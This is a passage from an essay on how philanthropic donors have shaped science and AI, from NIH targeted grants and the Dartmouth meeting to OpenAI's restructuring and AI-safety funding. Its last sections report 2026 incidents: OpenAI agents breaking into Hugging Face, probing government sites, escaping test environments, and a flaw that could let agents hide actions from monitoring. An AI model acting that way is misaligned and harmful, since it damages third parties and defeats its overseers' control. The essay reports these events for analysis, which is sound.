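The evidence for these conditions is thin. Anyone who judges the cases against them already knows how each case ended, and can easily decide that Golden Rice had no adopter because no country has adopted it. The three disappointments are also too alike, since all of them tried to help poor farmers and were partly funded by the Rockefeller Foundation. Their trouble with adopters may have more to do with reaching poor farmers than with philanthropy.

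The successes are also a biased sample, since several are ones that foundations' admirers keep citing, which Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* calls the "greatest hits". But even a random sample of nine would prove little. If 28% of all successful gifts had no adopter, a random sample of nine would include none of those gifts about one time in twenty.

Chance could also explain some of the difference between the successes and the failures. Two cases had no adopter, and both are among the three disappointments. If those two cases had been picked at random, both would have been disappointments one time in 22. That would be impressive if we had tested only one condition, but it is less so because we tested eight. The arithmetic about who pays is a better reason than this count to believe that adopters matter.

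### What it costs to redirect a researcher

A donor with no ready team can try to recruit one from another field. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) gives the best measurement of how much money it takes to attract scientists whose earlier work was on something else. It uses data from the NIH, which lets scientists propose their own topics for most grants but sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and invites applications.

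He first needed a measure of how far each scientist would have to move. A text-matching method compares a scientist's earlier papers with the new topic:

similarity = sum over all terms of (the term's weight in one text × its weight in the other)

A term's weight in a text rises with how often the text uses it and falls with the square root of how common the term is across all research. The score multiplies a shared term's weights in the two texts, so a term that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much if both texts use it equally. Two scientists who mention the same rare leukaemia probably have more in common than two who both mention cancer.

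Myers then studied who applied. In his model, scientists apply if the grant money they can expect, given the sum on offer and the number of rivals, outweighs the trouble of applying and changing topic. Some calls offered more money and some were closer to a scientist's earlier work. He compared how much each of these raised the chance of an application to estimate how much extra grant money would offset a change of topic.

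Persuading scientists to change direction even slightly was expensive. It took a fourfold increase in expected funding to shift a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. Myers illustrates the size of the shift with a team that has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very close next project, and a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The team would want about four times the funding to choose the HIV relative over dengue, although most outsiders would struggle to tell the two projects apart.

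Similarity to earlier work also predicted applications much better than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Scientists who were paid to change research direction didn't stick with the change either. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a plain-language account of the work, Myers (2019) describes comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than any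 of the NIH's common grants provide and means that $100 million would be enough for about 25 scientists.

Targeted grants can still be worthwhile, because the money pays for research as well as for the change of topic. Myers finds that more productive scientists tend to pursue these grants, and this may more than offset the extra cost. His figures also come from biomedical scientists, who have long training and use laboratory equipment that often costs over $100,000 per item. A programmer or a new graduate would probably be cheaper to redirect.

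Two other studies suggest that funders have limited influence over established researchers. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compares European Union and NIH programmes, and finds that strategic funding changed the projects scientists described in their grants more than the papers they later published. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) asked researchers to imagine a grant of random size and length and choose the two most important changes it would allow. Longer grants made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. So a donor's long-term commitment may do little to encourage risk-taking by scientists who could lose their jobs in the meantime.

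The successful donors mostly avoided this cost. McCormick chose a laboratory that had already tested progesterone on animals. Weaver paired physicists with biologists, so the work could change direction without either having to learn a new field. The Guggenheims trained students, who had no earlier specialism to give up. Rockefeller's rice biotechnology programme spent a little over $100 million and eventually involved more than 700 scientists, or roughly $140,000 each. That figure isn't directly comparable with the $4 million, since many of the scientists were trainees or worked in Asia, where research cost less, and the dollars are from earlier years. But the gap is so wide that training new people was very probably cheaper.

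### Who gave them the right?

Independence is the condition that critics of foundations object to most. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society*, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford University, argues both against and for foundations. He calls them "institutional oddities" because they answer to almost nobody, can follow a donor's wishes forever, and receive generous tax subsidies. Voters can remove a government and customers can abandon a company, but neither can dismiss a foundation's trustees. Their tax subsidies mean the public helps pay for choices it didn't make. In Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, a reply to his critics, Reich adds that a foundation's influence depends on the size of its endowment, whereas democracy is supposed to give citizens an equal voice.

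Reich nevertheless thinks that foundations can justify their role through *discovery*, his term for long experiments that governments and companies are too impatient to try. A foundation can run the experiment and let citizens and officials decide whether to adopt the result. Government research agencies can experiment too, but politicians interfere with them, and Reich cites a US Senate bill to end nearly all of one agency's funding for political science. According to Stanford University's summary of his book *Just Giving*, ordinary people's gifts should instead spread power over public goods more widely.

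Larry Kramer, then the new president of the Hewlett Foundation, replied that public scrutiny already holds foundations to account. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* makes a similar point by comparing foundations with federal judges, who respond to informal pressures even though voters can't remove them. Reich agrees that foundations care about their reputations but thinks reputational pressure is a bad way to control them, because a foundation that fears embarrassment will avoid the risky work that justifies its existence.

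Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* argues instead for spreading the power to experiment among citizens. Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, suggested public grants open to anyone, with a jury or lottery choosing the winners. Reich doubts this would differ much from existing government agencies. The pill's history suggests he is at least partly right, since a jury drawn from the Massachusetts public in 1953 would probably have refused to fund research that broke state law.

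Reich's defence fits some cases better than others. India's elected government chose to buy Borlaug's wheat, much as Reich recommends. But the adopter may be a company. Voters had no say when WhatsApp encrypted its messages or when Vertex set the price of its drug, although users and regulators had some influence. The people who bear the risks may also live in another country. The women who first took Enovid in Haiti could not hold McCormick or her researchers to account.

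Reich also worries too little about the size of foundations. In the same Boston Review reply, he calls the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year "puny" beside the more than $350 billion that American companies and the federal government spend on research and development, and he sees no urgent need to cap foundations' size. But McCormick's $2 million was far smaller. If small gifts can change a technology used by millions, a foundation's share of total spending doesn't reliably indicate its power. Reich admits he doesn't know whether foundations deliver enough discovery to justify their subsidies.

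The twelve cases suggest that donors could accept more oversight without giving up what made them useful. Asian rice, the genome project, Signal and Let's Encrypt all succeeded with several funders in charge, while the Rockefeller Foundation was fairly free to run its Mexican corn program as it chose, and the results were disappointing. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* welcomes the freedom to explore neglected paths but warns against institutions that escape accountability. The pill needed a donor who was free to ignore politicians, but not one free of all oversight. An outside medical committee could have required Pincus to follow up the women in Puerto Rico properly, and McCormick could still have paid for research that no politician would support.

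## What have donors already done to the course of AI?

The Rockefeller Foundation, which had funded new wheat varieties and molecular biology, also funded the meeting that gave artificial intelligence (AI) its name. It had already financed a 100-ton mechanical computer at MIT in the 1930s, and in the 1940s it supported the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on feedback in machines and bodies. In 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, asked the foundation to fund a summer of research there on machines that could think.

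According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month meeting at Dartmouth. Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks. Warren Weaver had doubts and left the decision to Morison, who told McCarthy that people at the foundation found the subject hard to grasp and would risk only "a modest gamble". McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, remembered asking for $15,000, and Judith Hertog, in Dartmouth's alumni magazine, gives $14,000 and says the meeting lasted eight weeks. The archive holds the letters, so its figures are probably right, but in all three accounts the foundation gave about half of what McCarthy wanted.

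The meeting in 1956 achieved little directly. The money came through the previous December, when most scientists had already planned their summer. Some never came, and almost all the others stayed only briefly. McCarthy recalled "no real joint work" and doubted that he had spent the whole $7,500. Only two groups had results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned to play checkers. Both groups had started without the foundation's support. McCarthy did borrow an idea from Newell's group that he later used in Lisp, a programming language popular with AI researchers for decades.

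The research would have gone on without the grant. IBM, Bell Laboratories and the RAND Corporation, a think tank for the US military, helped their own researchers attend. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) finds that the field's later growth depended largely on public money, most of it from the US Defense Department. The Philanthropy Roundtable's claim that the $7,500 "initiated a vast and valuable new area of knowledge" therefore gives the foundation too much credit.

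The name "artificial intelligence" may have mattered more than anything the scientists did that summer. McCarthy had recently edited a book of papers with Claude Shannon, who insisted on a modest title, and this time McCarthy wanted to state the goal openly. He believed the name helped in 1958, when he and Marvin Minsky asked MIT for an artificial intelligence laboratory and got an enthusiastic reply. Newell and Simon preferred to call their work "complex information processing". Under that name, researchers might have felt less pressure to imitate people, an ambition that Acemoglu and his fellow economists now blame for the neglect of tools that help skilled workers. But McCarthy could have put the same name on a different grant application, so a donor has only a weak claim to credit for its effects.

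### Neural networks out of favour

A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. It learns from examples by strengthening some connections and weakening others. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how most researchers gave up on the idea after 1969, when Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with only two layers could do very little. At the time, nobody knew how to train networks with more layers.

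A two-layer network cannot switch on only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Either input alone must push the output on, so both together push it even harder. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by switching on only when both inputs are on and then keeping the output off.

The difficulty was getting a network to develop such hidden units by itself. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, showed how to do it with a method called *back-propagation*. The network first produces an answer, and the program compares it with the correct one to get an error signal for each output unit. It then works backwards through the layers:

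hidden unit's error signal = its sensitivity to input × sum over the units it feeds of (their error signal × the connection's strength)

A hidden unit therefore gets more of the blame if it has strong connections to units that were badly wrong. The program then adjusts every connection:

change in connection = learning rate × receiving unit's error signal × sending unit's output

After many examples, the hidden units come to represent whatever helps the network give the right answer. Engineers still use back-propagation to train the largest AI models.

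The US Navy's research office and the System Development Foundation (SDF) both paid for this work. Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* describes where the SDF's money came from. The foundation's parent, a non-profit that wrote software for the US Air Force, moved its business into a new company in 1969 and kept a controlling share of the stock. The company was worth about $8 million, and the foundation agreed to pay half of that to the US Treasury because public contracts had built the business. Three attempts to sell stock to the public failed, and the foundation could not start regular grants until the computer maker Burroughs bought control of the company in December 1980.

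SNAC's *Stanford University, Sponsored Projects Office, grant award files*, an entry in an archive catalogue, puts the foundation's first year's funding at over $11 million, more than the whole company had been worth in 1969. The trustees began with seminars on who was already funding what, because they wanted to support important work that other funders were likely to turn down. They settled on eight areas, including robotics, neuroscience, computational linguistics and computer music. They decided to spend everything within a few years, and closed the foundation in June 1988.

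Charles Smith, who ran the programme, looked for researchers himself. Slashdot's *The Believers* (2015), relaying a profile in the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, describes him telephoning Geoffrey Hinton, one of the few scientists still working on neural networks. Smith said he wanted to fund speculative research that would either fail or take a very long time to succeed. Applicants learned to make the same argument. In a letter to the SDF, the Salk Institute (1982) asked for five years' support for Francis Crick, who had moved from DNA to the brain. It argued that such work had little chance of public money after government cuts and that few foundations could appreciate it. The Institute had an interest in saying so, but Crick's fame makes it more believable that the subject made funding hard to find.

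The neural-network research also had other funders. Golden Goose Award's *AWARDEES* credits the Sloan Foundation, another private donor, with the money that brought Hinton and other young scientists together. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) names the National Science Foundation as well as the Navy. Other scientists were also close to back-propagation, so the SDF probably brought it forward by months rather than years. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledge that David Parker had independently derived a similar rule in 1985 and that Yann LeCun, in France, had studied a roughly similar one.

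The neglect of neural networks ended soon afterwards, at least for a while. By the late 1980s more than 100 companies were working on them, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, and a study by the Defense Department's research agency recommended spending $400 million on them over eight years.

The SDF also gave $15 million to start Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI) in 1983, according to *Stanford University centers and institutes*, an online reference page on doc.surf. Its founders included the philosophers Jon Barwise and John Perry, who tried to explain what a sentence means through the situations it describes. Here too the people were already working together. Macken's *Center for the Study of Language and Information Research Program* traces the centre to a long collaboration between Stanford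 and nearby industrial laboratories. CSLI operated until 2025, but today's language models descend from neural networks and owe little to Barwise and Perry's theory. Because the foundation had funded both approaches, it didn't have to know which would succeed.

Companies lost interest in neural networks again in the 1990s. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets money from both governments and private donors, started a programme on neural networks under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto. Its members included LeCun and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. The programme was cheap because CIFAR paid mainly for regular meetings and some research support, while the members kept their university jobs and other grants. It helped a small, scattered group much as Weaver's fellowships had helped users of the ultracentrifuge.

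In 2006 Hinton and his colleagues published a way to train networks with many layers by preparing one layer at a time. Six years later he and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began hiring their students and buying their start-ups. For the contest, the students used a collection of more than a million labelled pictures and fast graphics chips made for video games, neither of which came from CIFAR. Both would have existed without CIFAR, and somebody would then have noticed how well large networks worked. CIFAR probably helped most by ensuring that a trained group was ready to use them, which may have saved a few years.

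### OpenAI, the largest attempt

Unlike these donors, the founders of OpenAI tried to decide who would control AI. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, hoping to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform people at most valuable work, and to make sure everyone benefited.

OpenAI's founders announced $1 billion in support, but most of it never came as gifts. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, describe the $1 billion as donated. However, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) reports that OpenAI received about $137 million in its first four years, roughly a third of it from Musk. The $1 billion must be what the founders promised.

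OpenAI's mission helped it hire leading researchers with less of its donors' money. When Greg Brockman, one of the founders, offered jobs to ten of them at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, nine accepted. Many of them feared that companies would build dangerous AI hastily, and OpenAI's charter promised to avoid a "competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". The researchers were in effect donors too, since they gave up salary.

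In 2019 OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the non-profit's board, in which investors could earn only up to a set multiple of what they put in. Altman argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money otherwise, and the figures partly support his claim. Gifts had averaged about $34 million a year. Training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost $4.6 million, which gifts could have covered, though salaries and failed experiments cost much more. Within a few years, training a leading model cost over $100 million, or about three years of gifts.

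OpenAI also became less open. It had once intended to publish its technology for anyone to use, but it released GPT-3 without the source code. Campos and Schiff attribute the change at least partly to fear of what malicious people might do with the technology. Keeping the code private also helped OpenAI sell access, so its safety and commercial motives are hard to separate.

The non-profit's control got its hardest test in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Most of the directors who had voted against him then left the board. In 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the shares. Observer (2026) reported in March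 that the stake was worth around $130 billion, nearly 950 times the early gifts.

Critics conclude that donors lost control once the work needed more money than gifts could supply. People who lend their savings or invest billions expect a say in decisions, and employees who own shares have reasons to side with them. The board's defeat in 2023 is strong evidence for this view, because the directors had full legal authority to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last.

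OpenAI's defenders can reply that the donors kept more than most founders of a charity could hope for. The foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. The mission remains in the company's legal documents, and the foundation now has far more to give away than the $7.6 million it distributed in 2024. But Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company, which makes it less likely that one will overrule the other.

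The SDF's history also suggests that a stake in a company is more useful to a foundation for raising money than for controlling the company. The SDF held most of its company's stock throughout the 1970s, but the company's directors made all the business decisions and only had to keep the foundation's trustees informed. The trustees got what they wanted by selling the stock, and then spent the proceeds on science. The OpenAI Foundation may follow the same pattern on a much larger scale, with gifts that do a great deal of good but don't change how OpenAI builds its models.

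Donors who feel betrayed have few remedies. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned the charitable purpose for which he had given. In American states, the attorney general is normally responsible for protecting a charity's assets, and attorneys general have shown more power in such cases than donors have. In the late 1970s California's attorney general stopped the SDF from selling its shares to the investment bank Lehman Brothers, partly because Lehman had advised the company to become commercial. In 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated conditions before they let OpenAI restructure. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder, had helped petition California's attorney general to look into the restructuring.

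Some people in philanthropy have imagined that foundations could have prevented an AI arms race by engaging earlier. In 2018 the financier Stephen Schwarzman gave MIT $350 million towards a college of computing, enough to match ten years of donations to OpenAI at their earlier average. A gift of that size could have let OpenAI put off its search for investors, and perhaps publish more of its work. But it would not have paid for the models that followed or removed OpenAI's main rival, DeepMind. Google had owned DeepMind, the first company founded to build AGI, since 2014.

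### Laboratories that stayed non-profit

Two other laboratories kept their charitable status and gave up on building the largest models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in 2014 and later endowed it with $125 million, close to what OpenAI received in its first four years. Ai2 still publishes language models that anyone can use, but it has increasingly turned to work that companies have little reason to do, such as a free chatbot trained on scientific papers and tools that find illegal fishing (Skylight) and track wildlife (EarthRanger).

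EleutherAI began with volunteers on the chat service Discord who objected to OpenAI keeping GPT-3's code private. They built open alternatives and formed a non-profit in 2023. Stella Biderman, who leads it, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a prominent investor had offered to raise $100 million if they gave up charitable status. They refused, though their annual budget was less than $3 million. EleutherAI now studies how models make decisions and maintains datasets that many other researchers use. Biderman says it no longer tries to build the largest open models because others with far more money are doing so.

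Both laboratories have stayed independent but given up influence over the most powerful systems. Biderman's staff can triple or quadruple their pay by moving to a company, and some have. Foundations ask her how they can be sure she won't do what OpenAI did. Her refusal of $100 million is a good answer, but it does not bind whoever runs EleutherAI next.

Comparing the three shows that a non-profit can survive in AI if it chooses work that donations can keep funding. The comparison can't show whether OpenAI would have done more good by limiting itself to such work. An OpenAI that stayed small might have become another Ai2, useful to researchers and conservationists, while Google and other companies built the models that most people use.

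### Paying for AI safety

Donors also paid for a field that studies how advanced AI could do great harm and how to prevent it. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded one of its first organisations, the Singularity Institute, in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AGI. By 2005 he and his colleagues had come to fear that a superintelligent AI might kill everyone, and they turned to trying to prevent that. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), depended on a small group of private donors led by the investor Peter Thiel. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, worked on the same problem.

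These two groups supplied many of the field's ideas, including *alignment*, which means getting an AI system's goals to match what people want. But only a minority of their members had a background in technical AI research, which left them in much the same position as supporters of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology.

Larger donors arrived in 2015, when Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new group concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy began its own AI programme around the same time and had given $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. Even allowing for inflation, this is far more than Muehlhauser's estimate for the early years of bioethics.

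Donors paid for much of what a new field needs, including fellowships, conferences, online courses, university research and training programmes such as SERI MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers for six months. AI safety had no degrees or established journals, so donors had to judge applicants without the usual credentials. Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI, left to found the non-profit Alignment Research Center, where a team began testing companies' models for dangerous abilities. That team later became METR, an independent evaluator.

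The newer researchers were also better at winning over AI specialists. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Christiano, Dario Amodei and others, described the dangers as engineering problems that ordinary machine-learning researchers could study. This was closer to how Weaver had won over sceptical biologists. The field still draws complaints about insularity. Much of its work still appears on online forums without formal peer review, and some critics describe the field as nearly a monoculture.

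Donors can probably claim more credit for research on extreme risks than for anything else in AI's history, because hardly anyone else was paying for it before 2015. Companies would have done some of the work on alignment anyway, since they can't sell a model that ignores instructions, but they had much less reason to fund outsiders who might advise them to stop.

It is harder to say whether the result made AI safer. The same donors and researchers helped to create the companies now racing to build it. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who became their first investor. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and in 2021 started Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main rivals. Some people in the field think these companies are more careful than others would have been in their place, while others think they have mainly sped up the race. Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit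 that supports the field, was worried enough about such side effects to close one of its main programmes.

The sharpest dispute is over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which began in 2017 and gave Holden Karnofsky a seat on OpenAI's board. Critics say the money hastened dangerous technology. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, has answered that OpenAI would otherwise have raised money slightly sooner or from someone else. OpenAI received an average of about $30 million in donations every ten months, so the grant could have mattered for a while. But it would have made little difference after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

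By the same reasoning, the grant's main value lay in the board seat. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined it that year. In 2023 she and other directors voted to dismiss Altman, and she lost her seat when he returned.

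## Does AI development meet those conditions now?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million could matter to OpenAI in 2017 because the laboratory depended on donations. No leading developer does now, so a donor who wants to steer AI has to influence companies that don't need the money. How hard this is depends on which part of AI the donor wants to change. Only a handful of companies build *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Narrower parts of the technology, such as safety tests, monitoring software and tools for a single profession, cost far less to develop.

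The table gives a verdict on each of the eight conditions at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Frontier models | Narrower parts |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Not met | Met for work no company can sell, disputed for tools that help skilled workers |
| Groundwork | Not met: every new model is expensive | Disputed: many steps are cheap, but perhaps none is decisive |
| Ready team | Not met at non-profit pay | Met for small teams |
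| Independence | Disputed: donors are free to act but may lack time | Met for projects of two or three years |
| Adopter | Disputed: developers have slowed down but hardly changed direction | Met for safety methods, disputed for other tools |
| Early results | Not met: no agreed measure of direction exists | Met for technical tests |
| Momentum | Not met without new laws | Disputed |
| Weak opposition | Not met if the donor wants less autonomous AI | Mostly met |

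### What the companies leave unfunded

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capital investments in 2026, according to company forecasts collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of the money goes to chips and data centres.

Gifts are tiny by comparison. In *Future Problem-Solving*, the MacArthur Foundation's president, John Palfrey (2025), describes a $200 million pledge that ten foundations made in 2023 to support AI in the public interest. Another of his essays mentions Current AI, a $400 million body that foundations, governments and technology companies launched in 2025. Adding the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had given by 2023 brings the total to $930 million, which the four companies spend in about 11 hours. The total leaves out many smaller gifts, but it includes money from governments and companies, and donors spread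 their share over several years.

The OpenAI Foundation could change these proportions. Its shares in OpenAI were worth around $130 billion in March. If it gave away 5% of that each year, that would be $6.5 billion, or about three days of the companies' investment. Even then, a donor who pays to make general-purpose models more capable would add almost nothing to what companies already do.

Companies' reasons for neglecting some work have grown stronger. Google, Meta and Amazon together spent $45.2 billion more cash than their businesses brought in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of *Financial Times* reporting, gives these figures and reports that the biggest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing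 their results. Executives under this pressure will favour products that earn money soon over research that rivals could use for free.

Some of the companies' own staff have pointed to a gap of this kind. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI might soon advance faster than anyone could understand or control, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow it down deliberately. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, presumably know what their employers fund. But donors can help only if somebody can fill the gap, and nobody has yet shown how to slow every developer at once. The employees also asked the US government to support the work, and if it agrees, donors will have less to add.

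Donors can make less of a difference in safety research inside AI companies, because the companies now pay for more of it themselves. Anthropic is moving more than 100 people from improving its models' abilities to working on safety and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

It is harder to say whether companies neglect *augmentation tools*, AI systems designed to make people better at tasks they still direct. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect companies to underinvest in them. But companies already sell many AI assistants to programmers, doctors and lawyers, so a donor can't assume the whole category needs help. The best opportunities are probably tools for people who can't pay much, as the theory of directed technical change would predict.

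### A cheap step and the people to take it

Katharine McCormick could fund the development of the pill because chemists had already made the hormones. AI companies have similarly paid for the expensive groundwork, and outsiders can use some of it through open models, which anyone can download and modify. These usually trail the best closed models by months, so a small team can study models close to the frontier.

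But a donor who wants a different kind of frontier model has to pay to train one. Training a leading model already cost over $100 million a few years ago, so the ten foundations' $200 million would not have covered two. The donor would have to pay again within months to keep up.

Inventing a method can be much cheaper than training a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system that OpenAI has expanded to catch models misbehaving. The system inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each *token* (a word or part of a word) and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. If the investigators raise an alert and staff can't rule out a serious violation within 30 minutes, staff are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses an extra 20% on top of the computing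 it monitors.

Suppose a company runs $1 billion of such computing a year, so its monitoring costs $200 million. If a donor gave a small team $5 million and it found a method that worked as well for half the price, the company would save $100 million a year by adopting it. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a method developed with a small gift could spread without the donor paying companies to adopt it.

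Nobody knows which method would matter most in AI. McCormick knew which experiment she was paying for, and Pincus already had good results in animals. An AI donor today is more like the Conservation Foundation's panel in 1953, which had 25 possible approaches and little basis for choosing among them. Spreading the money over many small projects makes sense when each is cheap, but most of the gifts will then change nothing.

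Keeping skilled people is also expensive. Staff at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI can triple or quadruple their pay by moving to a company. Suppose a non-profit employs 50 researchers at $300,000 each, or $15 million a year. A $200 million gift would cover their salaries for about 13 years, but for little more than three if the non-profit had to quadruple their pay.

Some people will accept lower pay, as OpenAI's first recruits did. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people his company has recruited came because of some responsible practice it was known for. But this is limited evidence that non-profits can recruit the same way, because people who join a rich company for its principles don't have to give up much pay.

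A small team can still find problems a company has missed. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research discovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, although the reviewers have not verified this. Donors can afford teams of this size, but not a team that could build rivals to OpenAI's models.

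### Is there time for a patient donor?

Donors can still fund whatever they like, but outside reviewers also need companies to give them access. Anthropic promised in September to give "embedded evaluators" the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that neither has fully kept its promise, partly because both have intellectual property to protect. Pincus also relied on companies for the hormones he tested, but once he had them he could run his own trials, whereas an evaluator who loses access to a closed model can't continue the work.

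Palfrey calls philanthropy "patient capital" and argues that lasting change rarely comes from rapid, short-term measures. His example of a lasting institution built with shared resources is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which he says grew out of a coalition of philanthropic and government support. He thinks the United States missed its chance to make sure the internet's benefits were widely shared when the internet became commercial in the 1990s, but that it is still early enough to do better with AI. Building institutions takes years, so donors who want them in the 2030s have to start now.

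*Pacing the Frontier* gives reason to doubt that philanthropists have enough time, since it reports that the leading AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, progress could speed up sharply, and a field built over two decades, as Warren Weaver built his, might mature long after it could be useful. Even McCormick's comparatively quick project took seven years from her first cheque to an approved contraceptive. If the companies are wrong, as people often are when they predict success for their own technology, there may be plenty of time.

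A donor can find worthwhile projects without settling this question. Let's Encrypt opened to the public less than three years after its founders began working together, and software can spread much faster than seed or medicine. Projects this short would be useful on either view of AI's pace. Longer projects could still be worth funding, but their value depends on forecasts that nobody can make with much confidence.

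### Have developers changed course?

Events in 2026 give some evidence of whether the richest possible adopters will change what they do. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped for two weeks some of its *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Besides the break-in, it had early evidence that its next model might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI explained, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as they become more capable.

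In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, while The Straits Times reports that a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI tightened its security and set teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found several, including flaws that let them escape their test environments and reach the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

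So OpenAI, a leading developer, paused twice in three months despite competition, and the August changes caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security. But OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to act. Its software had attacked another company, and OpenAI could hardly keep training more capable agents in an environment they could escape from. The second pause lasted only 11 days. Outside reviewers helped with the repairs, but there is no sign that a donor or a donor's grantee persuaded OpenAI to stop.

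The leaders' public statements are weaker evidence than the pauses. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but they did not have to give anything up to do so. The Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that any of these companies could slow down whenever it liked, but that competition, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way.

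Anthropic has since gone further. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed *pre-training*, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei stressed that no security incident had caused the delay. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each new model before researchers can use it to help make the next one more capable.

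Anthropic's pause shows that a developer will sometimes slow down without an accident forcing it to, though Anthropic was in a good position to wait. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before the announcement, and that its smaller-scale research would continue during the pause.

These decisions affected the speed of development and the safeguards around it far more than its direction. Both companies kept building the same general kind of system. Anthropic's 14-day wait comes closest to changing the direction because it restricts one use of AI, though only briefly.

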